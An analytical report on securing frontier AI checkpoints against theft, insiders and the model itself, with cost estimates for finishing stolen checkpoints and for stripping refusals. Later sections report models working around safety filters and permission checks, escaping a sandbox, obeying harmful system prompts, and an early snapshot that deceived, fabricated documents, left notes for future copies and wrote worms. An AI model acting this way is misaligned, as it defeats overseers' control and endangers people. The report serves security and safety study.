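# How much protection intermediate and pre-release checkpoints of frontier AI models need

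## What a training run produces and what it means to secure it

A frontier AI model is about as capable as any that exists at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months, first until the model predicts text well and later until it carries out tasks well. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without asking the developer.

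Machines fail during a long training run, so the developer saves the model's weights repeatedly. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the file often includes the data needed to resume training. By the end, the developer has many checkpoints, ranging from nearly useless to more capable than any model on the market, and the public may have access to one of them or to none. Someone has to decide how well to protect each checkpoint and when that protection should start.

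### The copies one run leaves

A hypothetical training run for a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) starts with pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text and other data. A checkpoint saved before training has finished is an intermediate checkpoint. The earliest ones can barely form a sentence, while the last ones from pre-training write fluent prose and working code. None of these pre-training checkpoints has had safety training, the later work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. The files are handled by the engineers who keep the run going and by automated test jobs. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how such jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, fetch intermediate checkpoints at intervals and run them on separate machines.

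Pre-training often ends with extra rounds, for instance on long documents so that the model can take in more text at once. The result is the base model. It has most of the eventual product's knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering questions, so a user has to get an answer indirectly, such as by writing the opening of a document that would go on to contain it. The base model has not learned to refuse anything. Post-training teams handle the base model. Post-training covers all the later stages that turn it into an assistant or an agent, and it usually needs fewer machines than pre-training.

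The run then branches, and one branch produces a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but does not refuse harmful ones. Developers make it for testing, because they learn little about whether a model could help with a weapon if it refuses to try. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of doing so unaided, while the fully trained model refused. The people who use a helpful-only model are usually staff who test for dangerous abilities, but outsiders sometimes get access to similar versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's published account of its testing, mentions external evaluators who work with versions that have had harmlessness training, versions that have not, or both.

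On the main branch, the developer trains the model on worked examples and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Snapshots from this stage can be very capable at programming, mathematics and agentic tasks. Their safety training may be complete, partial or absent, depending on the order of the stages. Researchers who design the tasks work with the snapshots, and the training system keeps sending updated weights to the servers where the model attempts the tasks, so the weights are not confined to one storage system.

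A few late snapshots become release candidates. These have the full range of abilities and the full safety training, and product teams, staff on pilot projects and outside testers all use them. A release candidate is a pre-release model, meaning a finished or nearly finished model that the developer has not yet made public. Some of a model's protection may sit outside the weights file. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity. The extra blocking must therefore come from filters and access rules outside the weights, and a thief who took only the file would not be bound by them. That matters for a model like their predecessor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged in June 2026 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

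The last group is models in internal deployment, which a developer uses for its own work, whether or not the public has access. Such a model may be the company's strongest, and it may have the safety training of a finished product or be a research version with less. Many employees can use it for coding and research, but few need the file containing its weights. RAND, a US research organization, observes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most uses do not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can make copying hard by putting an interface between the user and the file.

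### What a checkpoint file holds

Adam, the most common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent corrections to that weight and one of their squares. These averages are called the optimizer state, and the developer saves them with the weights so that training can resume where it stopped. Wan and colleagues list the rest of a checkpoint's contents, which are tiny by comparison: the position in the training data, the step number, the schedule for the size of the corrections, and the state of the random number generator.

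A checkpoint's file size depends on how many bytes it stores for each parameter. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, count 12 bytes, with four for the weight at full precision and four for each of the two averages. Their checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 gibibytes, or about 2 terabytes. The file leaves out the two-byte weights that the machines compute with, because the software rebuilds them on loading. *TierCheck* (2026) includes those two bytes, for a total of 14. That is seven times the size of the two-byte model alone, which *LLMTailor* (2026) gives as the minimum for a full checkpoint.

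For the invented model of one trillion parameters the arithmetic is short:

| What the file contains | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone, ready to run | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Full-precision weights and optimizer state | 12 | 12 terabytes |
| The same, plus the two-byte weights | 14 | 14 terabytes |

To run the model, a thief needs only the weights from the checkpoint (the first row). The optimizer state doesn't help with that, but it has some value to a rival who wants to continue training exactly where the developer stopped. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential for restarting training, and *LLMTailor* warns that a run resumed without it can become unstable. If the stolen file is the 12-terabyte kind, the thief can extract the four-byte weights and round them down to two bytes. RAND notes that abusing a model also requires computing power to run it and knowledge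 of its architecture, the layout of its parts, which an attacker might infer from the weights.

The difference in size also affects detection. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the full 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about 31 hours to move, while the 2 terabytes of weights take about four and a half. An alarm tuned to the size of a full checkpoint would miss the theft of the weights alone, which are enough to run the model.

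A company also has more than one file to protect. Wan and colleagues counted how often ByteDance's platform had to re-split a checkpoint across a different set of machines over six months. It did so 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move a model from one stage to another, and 19,844 times to run tests. These figures cover many models, including image and video generators, so they do not describe a single frontier run, but about 95% of the re-splits were for something other than resuming pre-training. Under the company's older practice, each of these jobs downloaded the checkpoint, re-split it and uploaded a new copy. A company that guards its main store well can still lose the weights through a forgotten duplicate, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its routes to theft.

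### Five levels of protection

RAND also supplied the security level (SL) scale that most of this discussion uses, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker classes with rough figures for the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper size of the operation |
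|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state infrastructure |
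| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge |

The levels are cumulative, and the measures get much more intrusive at higher levels. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops, and the company tracks copies across its network. At SL3, authorized staff must work through restricted interfaces. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the weight store. At SL5, the store has no connection to the outside world except for production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

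The scale is less exact than the table suggests. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Companies' current levels are even harder to establish because companies do not publish them. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

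### Theft, insiders and the model itself

"Securing a model" can refer to three different problems. One is theft by outsiders, in which someone without authorized access breaks in, or gets in through a supplier or a stolen password, and copies the weights. The RAND scale fits this problem better than the other two.

Insiders already have access. An employee may copy the file, or may use a helpful-only model for something harmful without copying it, which a defense built to spot large transfers would miss. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The obvious remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this. Some insisted that the number of people with access be in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

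The third problem is unauthorized action by the model. It might try to copy its own weights elsewhere, interfere with research, or bypass a control that keeps it from finishing a task. Anthropic found mild forms of this when its own staff used Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic saw no independent goal behind these cases; the model was trying to complete the user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. These incidents were minor, but Anthropic warns in the same system card that the model may be harder to monitor than most. Thiergart argues that developers should treat capable models as a new kind of insider, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*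 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view.

A stored checkpoint does nothing until someone runs it, so the risk is theft. A reinforcement-learning snapshot also poses a risk through its own behavior, because it is already taking actions on the developer's machines before it has gone through pre-release tests. RAND's levels measure resistance to theft, so a high level does not by itself show that a developer has the model's behavior under control.

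### Why the release date says little about danger

Opening a model to paying users through a company's own servers hardly changes the risk of theft, although the release date is an easy one to attach a rule to because everybody can see it. The weights stay where they were, and they were as useful to a thief the day before. Release changes who may send the model requests, which affects the risk of misuse by customers.

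Released models are also not necessarily the strongest. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen unnamed people who spoke to the news site Axios, the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They did not quantify the gap, and people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter are not a random sample of staff. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes to unreleased models some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

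Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A rule that takes effect at release would never apply to those models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

### The question and three answers to it

There are three broad answers to how strongly a developer should protect each copy, and from when. All three have full protection, meaning the security level the finished model needs, in place on the day of release. They differ on how much protection is needed in the months before release.

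One approach is to build full defenses before the run begins and keep every checkpoint behind them, including early ones that can barely write a sentence. The developer then does not have to detect when the model becomes dangerous, and no half-protected copies remain from the early weeks. However, it must forecast how capable the finished model will be before training starts, in order to know which level of protection to build. RAND allows for a similar approach when it suggests that a company might apply measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

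Another answer is to increase protection as a model becomes more capable. Early checkpoints get ordinary corporate security and later ones get more. The developer defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. It also sets trigger points in advance, such as an amount of computing used, at which it tests the model or raises the protection. RAND's other suggestion, that measures might depend on each model's assessed risk, fits this approach. The approach relies on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, because testers who miss a dangerous ability won't know that the model has reached the threshold for it. It also relies on having the stronger defenses ready when a test result requires them.

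The remaining answer is to require full protection only by the time a model is released. During training, the developer keeps whatever security it normally has, and it adds the rest before the public gets access. This lets researchers work faster, because they load, move and test checkpoints all day and every control slows them down. An unfinished copy may also be worth less to a thief than the finished product, and may soon be out of date. This approach assumes that few capable attackers will try to steal a model before it is public, and that anything they could steal by then would do limited harm.

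## Estimating what a thief could do with an unfinished model

The case for waiting until release rests on the assumption that a thief could do only limited harm with a copy stolen earlier. The harm depends on what the copy can already do and how much it would cost the thief to finish it.

### How prediction improves during a run

Pre-training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the right next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average error in these predictions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%.

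Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this loss is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the extra loss from limited data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

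The original constants are slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the second term is 0.081 throughout, and only the data term changes:

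| Share of the data | Data term | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.125 | 2.024 | 13.2% |
| 50% | 0.097 | 1.996 | 13.6% |
| 75% | 0.084 | 1.982 | 13.8% |
| 100% | 0.075 | 1.974 | 13.9% |

The second half of the run lowers the loss by only 0.022, from 1.996. A developer who had planned from the start to use half as much computing, and had divided it ideally between model size and data, would have reached 1.994. A thief who takes the halfway copy therefore gets a model with nearly the lowest loss that half the computing could achieve.

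In many current runs, the loss flattens out even more. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more than the most efficient amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the second half of the data lowers the loss by only 0.013.

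These estimates are not reliable to the third decimal place. With the original constants, the second half of the Chinchilla run lowers the loss by 0.031 rather than 0.022, and frontier runs are far larger than the experiments behind the formula, which went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. When both formulas were fitted to part of one dataset, the new one had about a sixth of the older one's error on test runs far outside the fitted range, but when both were fitted to the whole dataset, their errors were nearly equal. Still, with either set of constants, most of the improvement comes early in the run.

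Loss is also a poor measure of danger. It averages over every token, and the knowledge that matters for a weapon or a cyberattack affects very few of them. A fall of 0.02 could reflect slightly better grammar everywhere or a large gain in one narrow field. Loss is even less informative after post-training. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 small models trained from scratch, found that a lower loss at that stage does not reliably mean better answers.

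### Why a mid-run copy looks weaker than it is

The formula describes finished runs. A checkpoint from the middle of a run does worse than the table suggests because the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction at each training step, is still high. Large corrections help the model learn quickly but keep pushing the weights away from the best values nearby, so developers lower the rate towards the end to let the weights settle.

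Qi and colleagues measured the effect by training models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule, and comparing them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. All the models then got the same short round of instruction training. At 40 billion tokens, the two kinds scored almost the same on simple language tasks, 49.4% against 49.1%. On the easiest level of a mathematics test, with 16 attempts per problem, the finished model solved 18.0% and the mid-run checkpoint 9.4%. These were tiny models with low scores, but a tester who looked only at the language tasks would have missed the gap in mathematics.

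A thief can close much of this gap by finishing a stolen checkpoint the way some developers routinely finish their own. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run. Whenever the team wanted a finished model, it copied the current checkpoint and lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy while the main run continued.

The final phase of training is short. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), it covers the last 20% of the tokens. *WSM* (2025) describes a test that used 100 billion tokens on a model already trained on 7 trillion, an increase of about 1.4%. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, larger models gained more from the phase, although the models compared had well under a billion parameters.

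A flat loss before the learning rate drops can be misleading. In the run behind *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a very small model, the loss barely moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, and an observer thought training had stalled. Nearly all the remaining improvement came after the learning rate started to fall. Anyone who judges a copy by its current loss would undervalue it most just before the learning rate falls, which is also when the copy is easiest to train further.

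A thief with several checkpoints may not need to train at all for this step. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which covers models of up to one trillion parameters, shows that averaging the weights of successive checkpoints imitates a falling learning rate. On most tasks, the averaged model beat one trained with a conventional final phase. Averaging needs hardly any computing, so ten late checkpoints together are worth more than the best one alone. However, the developers averaged checkpoints from a late training stage that used carefully chosen data, and averaging cannot supply what the model would have learned from such data.

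### What open models could do at each stage

Frontier companies do not publish their intermediate checkpoints. The US-based Allen Institute for AI publishes those of its Olmo models, along with the training data. *How2Everything* (2026) tested these checkpoints on writing practical instructions, which bears more directly on misuse than most benchmarks do. The model gets a goal, a list of materials and a required number of steps, and has to write a procedure. A second model then checks the procedure for any critical failure, such as a missing step. The prompt includes three examples, so even a model that only continues text can take the test.

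The scores below are the percentage of procedures without a critical failure. The shares of pre-training count up to the last pre-training checkpoint tested.

| Point in training | Olmo 2, 32B | Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo 3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 1.8 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| 20% | 10.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 25.5 |
| 60% | 15.0 | 22.0 | 26.9 |
| 80% | 15.6 | 21.5 | 30.9 |
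| 100% | 17.7 | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| Finished base model | 35.5 | 24.9 | 38.3 |
| After post-training | 40.6 | 30.2 | 43.2 |

The larger Olmo 3 had half of its eventual score after a tenth of pre-training. Olmo 2 at the same size had less than a third of its final score at that point, and gained more than half of it after pre-training ended. The share of the run completed is therefore a bad guide, on its own, to how capable a checkpoint is. The test covers everyday topics such as cooking and electronics. GPT-5 scored 68.0 on it, so none of these copies was close even to the 2025 frontier.

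The jump between pre-training and the finished base model comes mainly from mid-training, a short stage in which the developer feeds the model its best data, with plenty of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give scores before and after the late stages of base-model training for several open models:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science and medicine, multiple choice |
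|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32B | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 72.3 → 75.6 |
| Marin, 32B | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 70.4 → 75.9 |
| K2-V2, 70B | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 | 75.6 → 75.7 |
| Apertus, 70B | 34.2 → 40.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 68.6 → 70.5 |

A model has almost all of its final factual knowledge of science and medicine by the end of ordinary pre-training, but its skill in mathematics and code is still growing fast. Olmo 3 improved sharply in both through mid-training, which averaged the weights from two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each. The learning rate had already fallen to about a tenth of its peak before mid-training began, so better data probably explains more of that improvement than the further drop in learning rate does.

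Later checkpoints can be worse than earlier ones at some tasks. Olmo 3's mathematics score dropped from 69.7 to 61.4 when the team extended the model to long documents, and *ArchSpace* (2026) reports lower scores on some language and trivia tests after mid-training. A thief with the whole series can pick the best checkpoint for a particular task.

Post-training improves a model's skills more than its knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the base model of its earlier V3. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the score on a broad knowledge test rises from 88.5 for the ordinary V3 assistant to 90.8 for R1. On a mathematics competition it rises from 39.2 to 79.8, and in programming contests from the 59th percentile of human competitors to the 96th. On real software repairs it rises only from 42.0 to 49.2, which the company attributes to having little training data of that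 kind.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, longer reinforcement learning raised the share of correct attempts but eventually reduced the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 tries. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning selects among abilities instead of teaching them. If that holds for frontier models, a thief could get some of the later skill out of a base model by asking many times and checking the answers. This works for a program that either runs or crashes, but it works badly for a laboratory procedure, where each check is slow and expensive, and for long cyberattacks, where one wrong step can end the attempt.

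Theft of an early checkpoint is more worrying for threats that depend on knowledge, such as some biological threats. For long tasks that a model does on its own, such as hacking a network, checkpoints from late pre-training and post-training matter more.

### The price of finishing the job

DeepSeek reports that R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and cost $294,000. That includes 101,000 hours for an experimental forerunner, 5,000 for preparing training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself, but not the company's trials on a smaller model. The full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to a DeepSeek paper quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), and Ettinger and colleagues give the price as $5.576 million. Turning V3's base model into a reasoning model therefore added about 5% to the GPU-hours and the cost.

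Post-training takes a larger share of computing in newer work. Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted the GPU-hours of every stage of Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, everything after pre-training took 14% of the final run. Reinforcement learning alone took 17% of the whole project's computing, including experiments and failed runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the most efficient share for reinforcement learning rises with model size, from about 20% of total computing at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Those models are thousands of times smaller than frontier ones, so any figure for a frontier run is a guess.

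The Olmo figures show roughly how much a thief would have to spend to finish training a stolen checkpoint. The last column applies the same proportions to a hypothetical frontier run that uses $200 million of computing.

| What the thief does | GPU-hours for Olmo 3, 32B | Share of the whole run | Cost for the invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of training on worked examples | 9,000 | 0.7% | $1.5 million |
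| One mid-training run, long documents, worked examples | 47,000 | 3.9% | $7.7 million |
| All stages after pre-training | 167,000 | 14% | $27 million |
| Last 10% of pre-training, then all later stages | 272,000 | 22% | $45 million |
| Second half of pre-training, then all later stages | 692,000 | 57% | $114 million |
| The whole run from scratch | 1,217,000 | 100% | $200 million |

A thief who takes the model halfway through pre-training and completes the developer's plan saves 43% of the computing. At 90%, the saving is 78%. The saving equals the share of pre-training already done multiplied by pre-training's share of the whole run. With DeepSeek's proportions, the savings are 47% and 85%. If post-training took 28% of the total, they would be 36% and 65%. As post-training grows, a copy stolen before it begins saves the thief a smaller share of the computing, and a copy stolen near its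 end saves more.

But a thief could skip the rest of pre-training and go straight to the later stages, which would cost $27 million in the invented case, however early the theft. If the theft happened halfway through pre-training, the resulting model would be somewhat weaker than the developer's. Making that weaker model from scratch would have cost about $114 million, so the theft would save the thief three quarters of that cost.

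The cheapest row, training on worked examples alone, may be the most important. Olmo 3 scored 66.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition after this training. The first released version scored 72.5, and a version with a much longer round of reinforcement learning scored 78.1. Many of the worked examples came from other companies' open models, and the Allen Institute has published the set. One round of training on them took 256 GPUs about a day and a half, or roughly $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek similarly trained several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared for R1. The Olmo 3 figures are for a finished base model, and a half-trained one would gain less.

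Finding a good training recipe takes far more computing than following one. Morrison and colleagues attribute to development 82% of the Olmo 3 project's computing, and 97.5% of the computing for mid-training and choosing its data. With experiments included, the stages after pre-training used slightly more computing than pre-training. A thief can avoid much of this development by using a published recipe. In a small example from *ArchSpace*, a long-document recipe tuned on one model design also worked on another without further tuning. But a published recipe provides only public methods. The thief would still lack the developer's private training tasks, especially those for long agentic work, because they are not in the stolen file.

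### Who could have trained a model anyway

The price list shows that finishing a stolen model's training can cost a few percent of what training from scratch would. A thief may therefore be able to afford only the former, although people who think early checkpoints need little protection often argue that a thief able to finish the run could have trained a comparable model without stealing anything.

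The argument is most convincing for a rival company or a powerful state that already has a frontier-sized cluster and a good recipe. Such a thief gains time more than ability. Pre-training took about 47 of the 56 days from the start of Olmo 3's training to the evaluation of its larger reasoning model, so a copy stolen 90% of the way through pre-training would have saved around six weeks and freed the thief's cluster for other work. A few weeks may matter little in ordinary commerce but a lot in a close race between states. A thief with enough chips for the final training run but not for the experiments behind it could not have trained an equal model. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs account for only 10% to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies.

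The argument fails for a smaller state, a second-rank company or a well-funded criminal group. If such a group had $10 million to spend on computing, it could not train the hypothetical $200 million model, or even complete the second half of pre-training, but it could afford one mid-training run and a round of training on worked examples. For comparison, RAND's scale for the security of model weights sets the attacker's budget at up to $10 million for an operation that SL4 should stop and up to $1 million for one that SL3 should stop. Those budgets cover only the theft, but a group willing to spend that much on stealing a model presumably has some money left for the computing needed to make it work.

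The hardware is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Training all the weights in the usual way takes 14 bytes per parameter, which requires at least 175 of these GPUs and would cost about $350 an hour at a rental price of $2 per GPU. In practice a thief would need more GPUs, as well as engineers who can run a job of that size, which rules out most amateurs but not a competent start-up.

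The thief also doesn't have to be the person who finishes the model. A disgruntled employee with no training budget could post the file online or sell it. Once the file is public, the risk depends on whether anyone in the world can finish the model cheaply, and for a late checkpoint someone certainly can.

A better objection to worrying about early copies is that they may be no more capable than models anyone can download for free. In that case the thief gains nothing, however little it costs to finish the model. The formula gives a rough estimate of when this stops being true. Suppose a new run will use four times as much computing as the best downloadable model, with equally good methods. The new model would match the downloadable model's loss after training on about 28% of its data, plus a short final phase. It would do so sooner with better data or methods, and a little past the halfway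 mark with only twice the computing. Every checkpoint after that point would offer a thief something that isn't already freely available. Downloadable models have usually had post-training, though, so the stolen copy would overtake them in practical skill later than this unless the thief finished it.

This makes a reasonable case for lighter protection in the first part of a run, but not for keeping it lighter until release. Someone who steals the model at the end of pre-training gets most of its knowledge and the results of most of the expensive computing. Many groups that could never have trained the model themselves could do the remaining work.

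### What the files reveal about methods

A stolen checkpoint might also help a rival build its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that one file could contain the knowledge needed for that. They point out that algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better, are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and that a thief might learn one from a short conversation. On this view, a thief who wants a company's methods would do better to target its staff and code.

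The weights alone mostly reveal the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers. They don't contain the training data in readable form, the failed experiments or the reasons for each choice. Most research computing goes into finding out what works, so a thief who has only the weights lacks the knowledge that would help with the next model. But if the model was trained on the developer's own code and internal documents, the thief could ask the model about them.

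A full checkpoint reveals somewhat more, including the learning-rate schedule, which a rival would otherwise have to guess. The optimizer state can show which training algorithm the developer used for which weights. *Daedalus-150M*, for instance, used a newer method called Muon for its large weight matrices and a version of Adam for the rest. Muon keeps one running average per weight and Adam keeps two, so anyone with the file could tell which method trained which weights.

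A rival with a series of checkpoints can compare them to see how quickly the weights were changing, and test each one to see when particular skills appeared. Olmo 2's instruction-writing score, for example, doubled between the last pre-training checkpoint and the finished base model, so a rival could infer that something important happened in a short final stage. The rival would not know what data caused the increase, and the Olmo 3 team used 2.4 million GPU-hours on experiments to work that out for its own model.

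Hints like these could help a capable competitor rule out some dead ends and skip some experiments. They add little to the danger from criminals or terrorists, who want to use the model rather than build the next one. A developer can reduce this leak cheaply by storing the optimizer state and the run's records apart from the weights, and by deleting checkpoints it no longer needs. The latest weights would still need the same protection, because they hold nearly all of the model's ability.

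## How much missing safety training matters once weights are stolen

A checkpoint from late in a run can have nearly all of the finished model's abilities and none of its refusals. That seems to call for even stronger protection than the released model gets. The argument has four steps:

1. The checkpoint can do most of the dangerous things that the released model can do.
2. Safety training makes the released model refuse to do many of them.
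3. The checkpoint has had no safety training, so it doesn't refuse.
4. A thief who stole the released model would still have to deal with its refusals.

How much a checkpoint can do depends on when the developer saved it. A base model lacks much of the skill at long tasks that post-training adds, but a snapshot from late in reinforcement learning may have nearly all of it. Safety training makes models refuse harmful requests, though not every time. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, a known trick for getting around refusals worked about 25% of the time on one test. Refusals wouldn't get in a thief's way, however, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them.

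### What it costs to remove refusals

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an early result in which Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter assistant from Meta.

Even if a model has had safety training, someone who has its weights can undo it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the company's researchers tested what an attacker could turn it into. They cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its scores on general tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). On one written biology test, the safety-trained version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version without refusals and with extra training in biology beat the human experts.

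Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist removal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviewed these attempts and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently defeated them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them tedious. It also notes that people have already published thousands of open models with the safeguards removed.

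These models are much smaller than the largest frontier models, where removal would cost more. For the invented one-trillion-parameter model, renting the GPUs to remove refusals would cost about $8,400 if removal took a whole day, while training the base model on worked examples would cost about $1.5 million. A skilled thief who could steal either model would do better to take the released one, because removing its refusals is far cheaper than adding the skills the base model lacks.

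The filters and monitoring around a public service do not stop a thief either, since they are not in the weights file. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes such filters with a model, users can trivially switch them off. Developers rely heavily on these outside layers. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4 system card that weaknesses in the model's own refusals do not undermine its most important safety commitments, because those depend on safeguards separate from the model. Those safeguards protect the public service, but a stolen copy of the weights lacks this main defense against catastrophic misuse.

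Missing safety training therefore adds little to the danger of a checkpoint stolen by a capable thief. So the released model's weights need about as much protection as those of an equally capable unfinished model.

### Who would still be stopped by a refusal

Some thieves could run a model but not retrain it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that some malicious actors may currently lack the skill to retrain one. For a frontier model this group is probably small, since even running one takes competent engineers. They can also wait for someone else to do the retraining, so if a released model leaked onto the internet, its refusals might delay them only until a modified version appeared.

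Refusals matter much more when someone can send requests to a model but cannot copy it. An employee with ordinary access to an internal chat window can't retrain the weights, so the model's refusals and any filters on that window still apply. An early snapshot can refuse far less often than the finished model. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 using harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation starts. In one set of tests, Anthropic instructed the model to deceive an app's users, for instance by selling sham medical products. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Some early versions also readily helped to plan terrorist attacks when prompted.

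Part of the cause was that Anthropic had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts, an omission it discovered while investigating the results. It restored the data but also needed several other changes to fix the problem. A developer therefore can't assume that a snapshot has the safeguards planned for that date.

The same reasoning applies if a developer exposes an internal model by mistake, such as through a test interface that outsiders can reach. If that interface lacks the public service's filters, the model's refusals are the only safeguard left, and an early snapshot may not have them. The developer can end this access by shutting down the interface, but it can't cut off access to stolen weights.

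### How early snapshots behave

Safety training also affects what a model does on its own initiative while it works for the developer. This risk doesn't involve a thief, and nobody has a reason to remove the training, so the argument that missing safeguards make a checkpoint more dangerous is strongest here.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

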